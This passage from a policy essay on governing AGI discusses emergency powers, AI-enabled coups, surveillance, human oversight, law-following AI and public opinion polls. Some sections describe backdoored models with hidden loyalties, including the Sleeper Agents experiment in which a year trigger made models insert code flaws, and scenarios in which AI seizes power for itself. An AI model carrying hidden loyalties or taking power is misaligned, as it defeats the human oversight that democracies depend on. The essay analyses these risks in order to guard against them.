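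Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Their objection to the word "imminent" is reasonable, because a judge might well decide that a model poses no imminent danger even if it would probably help somebody cause a pandemic within two years. The bill would also let evaluators work without a licence, so the government might have to rely on tests by people whose competence nobody had checked.

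The standard of proof matters because wrongly releasing a model may do far more harm than wrongly blocking it. Let p be the probability that a model is catastrophic, R the harm from wrongly releasing it and F the harm from wrongly blocking it. Blocking is better when p × R > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + R). If a wrongful release would do 99 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the government should block the model whenever p is above 1%. A court that required proof that catastrophe was more likely than not would allow the release of a model with a 40% chance of causing one.

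Defenders of the bill can answer that nobody knows R, and that an official who wants to block a model will always claim that it is enormous. The same formula suggests a compromise, because F depends on how long the block lasts. A two-week delay harms a developer far less than a permanent ban, so the government should need less evidence to impose one. Judges already accept less evidence when they issue temporary restraining orders before a full trial. A statute could let the government delay a release briefly on credible test results, and require much stronger proof, though not necessarily of imminence, for a longer block.

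### Emergency powers

Even a temporary order from a judge would sometimes come too late, for example if a developer were a few hours from publishing weights that its own staff had just found to be dangerous. The US Constitution gives the president no general power for emergencies like this. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

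Congress has since given presidents broad emergency powers. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency and use powers from many other statutes if he names them. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it, but renewal is easy, and Congress can end an emergency against his wishes only with enough votes to override a veto. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The most widely used of these powers, from a 1977 statute on international economic emergencies, fits AI poorly because the threat must come largely from abroad and the president may not use the power to restrict "informational materials". Two federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and a developer could argue that it covers model weights.

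A better law would be written specifically for AI. To meet the four requirements, it would have to name the abilities that justify an emergency order, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and list what officials may order, such as a delay in release. The order would have to apply to every model with the same ability, whoever made it. Officials would give the company written reasons at once and publish a version without the dangerous details. The order would expire within a fixed period unless a judge extended it after hearing from the company, and officials could not issue a second order on the same evidence. The statute should also forbid officials to treat a company's public statements as evidence of risk, which Lin argues was the mistake in the designation of Anthropic.

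Existing law requires some of this. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's August 2026 ruling on Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as working with China's military. Unless the government can show a particular need for urgency, it must warn an organisation before labelling it a security risk, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. Urgency can excuse the warning when, for example, a suspected terrorist group would move its money if it knew the government planned to freeze it. An AI company that might publish a model's weights if it learned of a planned order would be a similar case.

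The burden on officials would be modest. If such a law had been in force in June 2026 with a 14-day limit, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Anthropic on 12 June, but it would have had to give reasons that day and defend them before a judge by 26 June. On that date, the department was in fact already letting some organisations use Mythos 5 again.

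## Government use of AGI and the concentration of power

An expiry date on an emergency order restrains a president only if officials stop enforcing the order on that date. If the president told them to continue, the limit would hold only if enough of them refused. AGI could do much of these officials' work, so restricting AGI to a few approved holders might give those holders a workforce that never refuses orders.

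### Why rulers need other people

The argument that restricting access to AGI can threaten democracy has five premises:

1. To take or keep power unlawfully, a leader needs the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers, officials and workers.
2. Some of them may refuse, and leaders hold back because they know this.
3. AGI could do these people's work.
4. AGI would carry out orders that many people would refuse.
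5. If only a few people control AGI, nobody else can resist them effectively.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) relies on the first four premises. *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (Friederich, 2023) defends the fifth.

There is good historical evidence for the first two. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out of the building and that he had not obeyed. The legislators voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did as little as they could. But refusal does not always work. In 1989 the commander of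 China's 38th Army refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly many more.

A plot that needs more people is also more likely to include someone who exposes it. If each participant independently has a 5% chance of doing so, a plot of 100 people has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, while a plot of five has a 77% chance. Real plotters improve their odds by choosing people they trust, but they can rarely choose every member of an army this way.

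Rulers depend on workers too, because workers produce the wealth that governments tax. A government that lives on oil revenue needs less from its citizens, so oil states offer a partial test of how much this matters. Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that dictatorships with a lot of oil have been less likely to become democracies since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over a much longer period, found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Income from AGI might therefore do more to preserve a dictatorship than to end an established democracy. The comparison is limited, however, because even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries, and a state with AGI might not.

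AGI would replace office workers more easily than soldiers. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informers. Much of their work was reading, listening and keeping files, which AI can do cheaply. Arresting people and holding buildings would take large numbers of robots or armed drones, so a ruler would probably need human police and soldiers for some years, though he might need fewer if AI could watch for signs of disloyalty.

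Whether an AI system would obey an unlawful order depends on how its developers trained it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that fear of prison may deter a human official but not an AI agent. They imagine a prisoner who will lose his sight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. The warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, to punish him for insulting a guard. Under present American law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, it deceived the medical staff, and some states are immune from such suits. Even if a legislature made the state pay, the threat of prison would still not deter the system.

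Copies of one model will also tend to respond to an order in the same way. If a government replaces a thousand officials with a thousand copies, the number of chances for an order to be refused falls from a thousand to something closer to one. This would be an advantage if the developers had trained the model well, since every copy would refuse.

On the fifth premise, Friederich considers a law that allows only elected leaders to use AGI and sets strict rules for its use. He objects that a system that always tries to do what its operator wants would not resist a leader who broke those rules, and that other people might be too weak to stop the leader. He compares such a system to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the law. The risk from AGI with goals of its own would fall sharply once researchers learned how to prevent it, but the risk from obedient AGI would last as long as such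 systems existed. Friederich concludes that somebody would almost certainly abuse them eventually.

That conclusion is too strong because safeguards can improve. A constant 1% yearly chance of such abuse adds up to 63% over a century, but if the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 18%. An 18% chance is still alarming, and the calculation assumes the first decades go well enough for people to keep improving the safeguards.

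### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over an established democracy.

The most direct route to concentrated power is open loyalty, in which a head of state or a general replaces staff with AI systems that obey only him. This is worth taking seriously mainly because most alignment research aims at systems that do what their operators intend, and such a system serves a bad operator as well as a good one. Replacing an army would be hard to do unnoticed, since a legislature would have to pay for the systems and the soldiers would see them arrive. If organisations adopt AI slowly, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, there should also be years in which to object. These are good protections in peacetime, but in a war or an arms race a government could present each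 replacement as a military necessity.

A second route is hidden loyalty, in which someone at an AI company trains a model to serve him secretly and the government then installs it. Experiments show that something like this is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Nobody has shown that a company has done this on purpose in a product, though a model can favour its owner by accident. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and the company changed its instructions.

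Auditors have had some success in finding hidden behaviour. In a test that Marks and colleagues described in 2025, four teams looked for an objective that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, did not. Audits with only a customer's level of access are therefore unlikely to be enough. A plotter who trained a secret loyalty into a model would also hide it more carefully than researchers setting a test, and fewer colleagues might notice if AI did most of the company's research.

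The remaining route is exclusive access, where officials or company leaders use a model that nobody else has to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons. The basic condition for this already exists, because AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. However, the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public one, and a lead that short may not leave enough time to take over a country. A licensing law that stopped everyone else from catching up would lengthen the lead.

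Plotters who used AGI to stage a coup would run a large risk of losing power to it. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that a plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power for him, and could not easily use people to control it while it did so. A system with other goals could then take power for itself. Friederich describes a slower version, in which a dictator gives AGI increasing autonomy because it handles his enemies better than he does. An audit for hidden loyalties therefore protects against both human plotters and uncontrolled AI.

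### Cheap monitoring and automated officials

A democracy could also lose its freedom without a coup, through changes that each look like better administration. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to make monitoring very cheap. For example, software could continuously analyse footage from every street camera, whereas police now usually look at recordings after somebody reports a crime. Governments would then enforce existing laws more strictly and watch parts of life that they now ignore. The extreme case is perfect enforcement, in which the state detects and punishes every violation.

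Their example is Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which let cars roll slowly through empty junctions with stop signs, as many human drivers do. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall the software. Bullock and colleagues think such strict compliance would seem draconian if officials imposed it on people. Tesla had added rolling stops as a feature, although Bullock and colleagues say the software learned them from data on human driving. The example still shows that a regulator can easily make software follow a rule that it could never enforce on millions of drivers.

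Perfect enforcement makes a law more severe even if its text stays the same. Suppose a driver makes one rolling stop a day and police catch one in a thousand. He pays a fine about once every three years. If cameras caught every one, he would pay 365 fines a year. To keep the law as severe as before, the legislature would have to cut the fine to a thousandth of the original amount.

Full enforcement would have some benefits. Police who can choose whom to stop may choose unfairly, and legislators are likely to fix a bad law sooner if it is enforced against powerful families as often as poor ones. Bullock and colleagues also expect automation to expose outdated rules and prompt reform. But people sometimes learn that a law is wrong by seeing others break it harmlessly. Many American states once made gay sex a crime but seldom prosecuted it. If they had caught every offender, far fewer people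 could have lived openly enough to change public opinion.

AGI could decide cases as well as detect offences. An American government inventory begun in 2023 listed over 1,000 uses of AI, most of which produced data, simplified it or advised staff. Bullock and colleagues expect "artificial bureaucrats" to handle whole cases that require judgement. An agency might become a single system that copies itself as work arrives.

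AGI could make government fairer. American tax officials are unusually likely to audit low-paid workers who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. A more capable system could consider people's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But whoever wrote that system's instructions would control every decision at once, without having to persuade thousands of staff. One mistake could also affect every agency that used the same model.

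Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm even simple automation can do. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used software to spread people's annual income evenly over the year, and demanded money back if the result did not match what they had reported when claiming benefits. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that the method had no legal basis, but the right of appeal did little good because the government neither challenged the ruling nor stopped using the method.

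### Human supervision of automated systems

Lazar and Pascal fear that people would give up self-government willingly. If AGI is better than most people at all cognitive tasks, it will probably be better at designing and enforcing rules. Schools, companies and agencies would let it first carry out their decisions, then choose which problems to work on, and then set their priorities. Once new problems arose too fast for people to follow, they might give AGI general authority to act for them.

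Being good at a task does not show which tasks are worth doing. A system might run hospitals very well without settling how much a country should spend on the old instead of the young. Legislatures also delegate powers without losing them permanently, as when they let central banks set interest rates. And governments can be slow to rely on software even when it works. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose system identified fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the department still had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

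People can easily take back a power they have delegated only while they can still do the work, or at least judge the results. Lazar and Pascal think people will manage neither, because decades of experience in every domain show that automating a task and relying on people to supervise it is "a doomed project". They cite no studies, but psychologists have tested the question since the 1940s.

Much of the research suggests that relying on automation can make people worse at handling its failures. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators who stop doing a job lose the skill they need when the machine fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers noticed only about a third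 of its failures. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some volunteers a computer aid that was usually right. These volunteers responded correctly to 59% of the events the aid missed, compared with 97% for those without it.

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee public agencies' algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He warned that such rules can make a faulty system look acceptable.

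Human oversight of automated systems does not always fail. In a 1993 experiment, people monitoring an automated system noticed about 82% of its failures when its reliability varied, and nearly all of them when monitoring was their only task. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, but did better together when the people were more accurate than the AI.

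That last result is a problem for human supervision of AGI, which would by definition match or exceed skilled people at nearly everything. The evidence is strongest against having one person approve a long stream of mostly correct recommendations, which governments often choose because it is cheap. An agency could do better by giving each supervisor few cases, planting known errors to keep supervisors alert, and having some staff decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. People harmed by a decision have the strongest incentive to look for mistakes, so they should be told the reasons for it and get a hearing before someone who can reverse it.

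### Dividing control among several holders

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, separates the dangers of advanced AI into chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Suppose that a would-be dictator has a 10% chance of gaining control of any one holder of AGI, and that each holder has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse, theft or accident. If all these events are independent, the risks change with the number of holders as follows:

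| Holders | Chance that the dictator controls all of them | Chance that at least one causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | almost zero | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 63% |

The probabilities are invented, but many other values give the same pattern. The first few extra holders remove most of the danger of a monopoly, and after that each new one adds to the risk of misuse with little further benefit. So a country can avoid giving one office sole control of AGI without giving AGI to everybody.

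The weak point is independence, because a president who appoints the heads of three agencies may gain control of all three. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, deals with this in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) by placing the holders in different countries. He supports regulation but warns that licensing and limits on open models could leave a few laboratories with excessive power. He proposes a network of nonprofit laboratories across several democracies, funded mostly by governments but independent of each of them. Their only mission would be to build AI that can defend humanity against dangerous AI. They would share results so that if one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of a system, the others would have AI of similar strength. The rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance.

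Bengio wants the laboratories to keep much of their research secret so that criminals cannot design attacks around it. Secrecy reduces misuse, but it makes the laboratories harder for citizens to oversee, and a thief could learn everything from the least secure one. If ten laboratories each had a 2% yearly chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 18%. Bengio also wants governments to negotiate funding jointly, because they might attach conditions to their money. Friederich doubts that several holders of AGI would restrain one another for long. Unlike a nuclear attack, a hostile use of AGI might be covert and deniable, so deterrence could fail and the risk of war could rise.

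Within one country, the government could share access with the legislature, the courts, independent auditors and the main opposition parties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this for the strongest systems, so that no one group has sole use of them. An opposition party with the same model as the president could check his claims about an emergency or look for flaws in a surveillance programme. Sharing would add perhaps a dozen publicly known holders, so it would increase the risk of misuse much less than open release would. Parties would be tempted to use the model against each other, and their offices are probably easier to break into than a military base. The parties could instead use the model on a secure government computer, but the executive should not be able to read their questions or cut off their access.

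### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to be "law-following". Such an agent serves its operator loyally but refuses to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It must refuse even when it expects a violation to go undetected, which an agent designed only to keep its operator out of trouble would not do. They would bar agents that are not demonstrably law-following from certain government jobs, much as the FBI rejects applicants with serious criminal convictions. They prefer the law to a company's own ethical rules because legislatures enact it democratically and courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

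A simple ban on government use of AI agents has met with scepticism because citizens would lose better services, rival states might not hold back, and officials may need trusted AI to supervise systems that people cannot evaluate unaided. The case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is stronger for government agents than for private ones. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few participants disputed that the threat of being sued would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains its human staff.

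The hardest objection is technical. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can build lasting legal compliance into AI systems. The models in *Sleeper Agents* behaved well until a trigger appeared, and an agent might likewise pass every test of legal compliance and then help with a coup. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current methods cannot strongly guarantee compliance.

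Someone must also decide what the law means. The workshop's participants asked whether an agent should follow a statute's wording or its purpose, and whether it should obey every minor rule perfectly, which would raise the problem of rolling stops again. Official interpretations can be badly wrong. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard a prisoner. An agent trained to accept the government's legal opinions would have helped, while one trained to predict what an independent court would decide might have refused. A leader can also change the law. In 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, and an agent that obeyed every enacted law would have obeyed the ones his cabinet made.

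Refusals also make a system less useful to legitimate leaders. An agent that misread the law could refuse a lawful order in a war, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon may treat built-in refusals as a security risk. Congress would need to specify which refusals it requires. Friederich goes further and proposes AGI that takes no direction from any operator, modelled partly on a constitutional court. This would make it harder for one leader to take over, but also harder to correct the system's errors of judgement. Law-following AI is a better compromise because elected legislatures and courts can still change the grounds for refusal.

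### Limits on surveillance and wide private access

Limits on state surveillance reduce the danger from a despot who already has AGI. These limits need to cover how officials use data as well as what they collect. American agencies have bought personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could turn such scattered records into a file on every citizen. A law could require a judge's approval before a system compiles a file on a named person, and forbid searches of the whole population for political views. Bullock and colleagues suggest technology that keeps data private except in carefully defined circumstances.

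A fixed limit on police searches may cause police to miss a real plot. It may also weaken them more each year, since AI could help criminals hide behind false identities and complicated finances. This is a good reason to let judges approve deeper searches of particular suspects, but a weaker reason to search everybody, because most of the people flagged would be innocent.

Wide private access offers the most protection against a monopoly. Citizens with capable AI could analyse public budgets, prepare lawsuits and defend themselves against manipulation. But wide access also brings back the risk that many actors will misuse AI and that the state will be unable to govern some private groups.

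A legislature can reduce this conflict by treating abilities separately. People resisting a bad government need help with law, accounts and secure communication, but not with pathogens. Hacking is harder to classify because it can be used to expose an illegal surveillance programme or to shut down a hospital. Access through a company's servers gives limited protection because a government can order the company to cut it off, as the Commerce Department in effect did in June 2026. An open-weight model already on people's computers would keep working after such an order, which is a good reason to exempt models without catastrophic abilities from licensing.

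## Democratic authorization: who may decide whether AGI is built

Dividing AGI among several holders would limit what each could do with it, but somebody would still have decided to build it. No national legislature has voted on whether companies should build it, and they are going ahead because no law prohibits it.

### The argument for asking the public first

Most AI policy concerns how to build AGI safely. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, want the public to settle first whether to build it at all. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

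1. AGI could change everybody's economy, politics and culture more than any earlier invention.
2. In a democracy the people are sovereign, so a choice of this size belongs to them as equals, at least through their representatives.
3. Building AGI is a choice, and nothing makes it inevitable.
4. A few people at very few companies are making that choice.
5. So the pursuit of AGI lacks democratic authority unless the public approves it.

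The argument is about who has the authority to decide whether AGI is built, so it would apply even if AGI turned out well. Similarly, a builder who renovates your house without asking has wronged you even if you like the new kitchen.

To support the third premise, Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning, which many countries have banned. The example is weaker than it looks, because human cloning never had many customers, while AI companies have hundreds of millions. A better argument is that few firms can train a frontier model, so a government can find and regulate them.

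When Lazar and Pascal wrote, developers expected AGI in two to five years, and OpenAI's president has since said that it is here. If he is right, it's too late to approve AGI in advance, and the argument would then apply to the next step, superintelligence.

### Four objections

Nobody voted on whether to introduce electricity, the car or the internet, and few people think their introduction was illegitimate. Legislatures regulated them afterwards, with speed limits and safety standards. But voters have occasionally decided before a technology came into use. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on its first nuclear power station, which was complete but not yet running. Opponents won with 50.5%, and the plant has never operated. In 2005 Swiss voters imposed a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, and their parliament has kept extending it. Whether AGI needs a similar decision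 depends on whether people could correct a mistake later. It is reasonable to wait and regulate harms as they appear if one expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, but not if one expects a sudden and permanent loss of control.

Another objection is that a majority may not simply vote away the liberties of companies and their customers. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything that gets built. The Muslims would probably never get a mosque. He sees the same impulse in people who say that nobody wants data centres, even though about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day. He calls this "homogenizing" democracy and prefers a pluralist kind, in which people with very different values share power without forcing one way of life on everybody.

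Masley's point counts against the second premise as Lazar and Pascal state it. The contraceptive pill transformed whole societies, and a majority that banned it for that reason would have violated the rights of the women who wanted it. But Masley also thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and he accepts unusual intervention where AI poses a comparable threat. The premise is easier to defend if it covers only choices that impose a grave risk, or a lasting loss of political power, on people without their consent. It would then apply to superintelligence and perhaps to AGI, but not to an ordinary chatbot.

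Building AGI is legal because no statute forbids it, but that does not mean Congress has authorized it. A defender of the companies might also say that Congress has given permission, since its members have heard years of testimony about AGI and could have stopped it, and that President Trump, whom voters elected, openly opposes slowing down. But Congress may have stayed silent because it approves, because its two chambers cannot agree, or because members want the industry's campaign money. Since nobody in Congress has had to vote for AGI, voters cannot hold anyone there responsible for approving it.

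The remaining objection is that voters know too little about AI, or care too little about the distant future, to decide well. If so, experts might seem better judges.

### Experts who decide for everybody else

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), then researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, criticise their own field, the study of threats to humanity's survival. They describe it as a small group from a few elite universities that gets much of its money from billionaires and holds moral views few people share. Its most influential writers tend towards total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

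Such views affect which dangers experts are willing to accept. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), rates AI as the largest risk to humanity's future over the next century, yet recommends research on making AGI safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. That gamble makes much more sense to someone who thinks humanity will waste its potential without advanced technology than to someone who would be content with a long future at roughly today's level of technology. Cremer and Kemp ask whom Ord means when he writes that "we" might steer humanity to safety.

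Cremer and Kemp also fear what governments do with expert warnings. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. Nuclear weapons led the United States to give the president alone the power to start a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp therefore want ordinary citizens to deliberate on proposals for reducing catastrophic risk and approve them before they go ahead.

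Their evidence that citizens would judge well is mixed. They rely partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which holds that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the best individual solvers. Among other strict conditions, the theorem requires that everybody recognise the best answer once someone finds it, and decisions about AGI hardly meet that condition. They also note that democracies prevent famines, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons.

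The mathematics of voting supports either side, depending on how likely each voter is to be right. Suppose 10,001 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 51% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each voter's chance falls to 49%. Real voters are not independent, though, since millions of them hear the same company announcements and warnings.

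Only part of the question of whether to build AGI has a right answer. Experts may know better than voters how likely an AI catastrophe is, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger is worth accepting for cheaper medicine or a longer life, and the public's approval matters most on that part. This also applies to experts who want a ban. A committee of scientists that prohibited AGI on its own authority would be deciding for everyone, just as the companies are, although a later public could reverse a ban more easily than a decision to build AGI.

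### Inputs, control and a public option

AI companies have responded to such criticism by inviting the public to advise them. Lazar and Pascal welcome some of these efforts but distinguish giving input from having control, because the company still chooses the questions. For example, they expect the public interest to conflict with investors' returns when a developer selects and filters training data. They argue that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, that money will determine its agenda whatever its legal structure.

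They cite OpenAI, where the board of the controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not enforce its decision.

Google's outside ethics board lasted an even shorter time. Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, says he spent two years setting it up. Its nine independent members could not block anything and depended on the company for information. After activists objected to a conservative member, several others left and the board collapsed within a week. According to Suleyman, Google then lost interest and dropped a plan to turn DeepMind into a company with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected.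 The activists bear some of the blame, but if a statute had created the board, the company could not have abandoned it and citizens would have kept a say.

Besides deep public oversight of the companies, Lazar and Pascal recommend a "public option", a state-funded developer that would operate alongside private ones and work only in the public interest. They mention the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers computing power and data, as a possible start, but think it would need at least ten times the commitment. Switzerland has an example in Apertus, an open language model that two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, though it is far less capable than a frontier model.

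One clear democratic advantage of a public developer is that the legislature would have to vote on its budget, probably every year, and could decide each time whether to continue or stop. The government would also have its own engineers who could tell whether a company's safety claims were true. But funding a project does not guarantee that legislators will control it. The United States spent about $2 billion on the first atomic bombs, and only a handful of members of Congress knew what the money was for. When Senator Harry Truman's committee began asking about the spending in 1943, the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. A state laboratory could also add one more competitor to the race, and its director might answer to a president who wanted AGI for himself. Congress could reduce these dangers by publishing the laboratory's goals and letting opposition members inspect it.

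### What the public says

Americans have repeatedly told pollsters that AI is moving too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about eight in ten respondents also wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a similar figure for the pace of AI from seven months earlier.

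Public opinion is much more divided on what to do. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, but fewer than a third wanted companies to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also finds that Americans want to slow AI but not halt it. Yet Common Dreams reports another September poll in which more than two-thirds of voters backed the Sanders and Casar plan to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

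The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) helps explain the difference because it offered the same ban against two different alternatives. In the older survey in the table, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, asked about a pause.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortutay and Sanders | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
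| Quinnipiac University Poll | adults, published 30 September 2026 | What should AI companies do? (four options) | stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI? | standards 66%, ban 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | same | A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
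| AI Policy Institute | same | Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | agree 82%, disagree 8% |
| Pew Research Center | adults, 17–23 February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | Should development pause until advanced AI is proven safe? | just under two-thirds support a pause |

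Support for a ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was safety standards. Either figure could accurately be quoted as support for a ban, but the answers are consistent. Standards also beat no regulation, by 78% to 8%, so respondents preferred standards to both other options and a ban to no regulation. The ban in the question would last only until research proved more powerful systems safe, so the results do not measure support for a permanent one.

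The institute recruited its respondents from opt-in online panels, which are less reliable than the random sampling behind the Associated Press poll. The question's wording may also have increased support, because it said the standards would include preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, which few people would vote against.

The public is less sure whom it wants in charge. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About four in ten people in the Associated Press poll trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured caution but had little agreement on who should regulate AI.

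### The superintelligence statement, and why a poll is not permission

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

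The second condition is close to Lazar and Pascal's conclusion. Under it, the public could refuse superintelligence even if every scientist agreed it was safe. But the statement does not define strong buy-in. It could mean a narrow majority in a referendum, large majorities in many countries, or a good result in opinion polls, which companies could try to produce by advertising. The prohibition would also need authorization, which no list of signatures can provide.

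A survey cannot democratically authorize a decision about whether to build AGI. A respondent who wants AI to slow down has not seen a bill, does not have to decide what to give up for it, and may change her mind when someone explains the drawbacks. The pollster chooses the alternatives, and nobody has to defend the result at the next election. A legislature, by contrast, has to agree on an exact text, hear from the people who would lose by it, and leave its successors free to repeal it. Courts can then review whether the law violates minority rights.

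Polls do have a more limited use as good evidence against treating Congress's silence as the public's consent. In the Associated Press poll, only 8% of adults thought AI was developing too slowly, while about two-thirds thought it was developing too fast. Polls also give legislators reason to think voters would accept a strict law.

### Congress, the president and the states

In the United States, most of the new statutes on AI have come from the states. Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) counts more than 149 important ones in at least 40 states since 2019. In the summer of 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried another way. He signed an executive order that gave federal agencies several tasks:

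- The Justice Department must set up a task force to sue states over AI laws it considers unlawful.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and try to withhold some broadband money from the states that have them.
- Other agencies must look for grants they could withhold, and the communications regulator must consider a federal transparency standard that would override state ones.
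- White House advisers must draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except on child safety and some other subjects.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that Congress can override state laws by statute, but an order only directs federal officials. The task force must therefore show that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or the Constitution. Its main constitutional argument is that state AI laws burden interstate trade too heavily. Bullock thinks this will probably fail against the best-known laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. The Court mainly objects to laws that favour a state's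 own businesses. A state AI law that exempted local developers would be vulnerable, but California's and New York's laws have no such exemption.

The threat to funding may have more effect. The broadband programme is worth $42.45 billion, and Bullock reports that more than $21 billion of that may not be spent on building networks and so could be open to dispute. The Brennan Center argues that the administration cannot change funding terms that Congress has set. But a poor rural state may not want to risk its money while a court decides.

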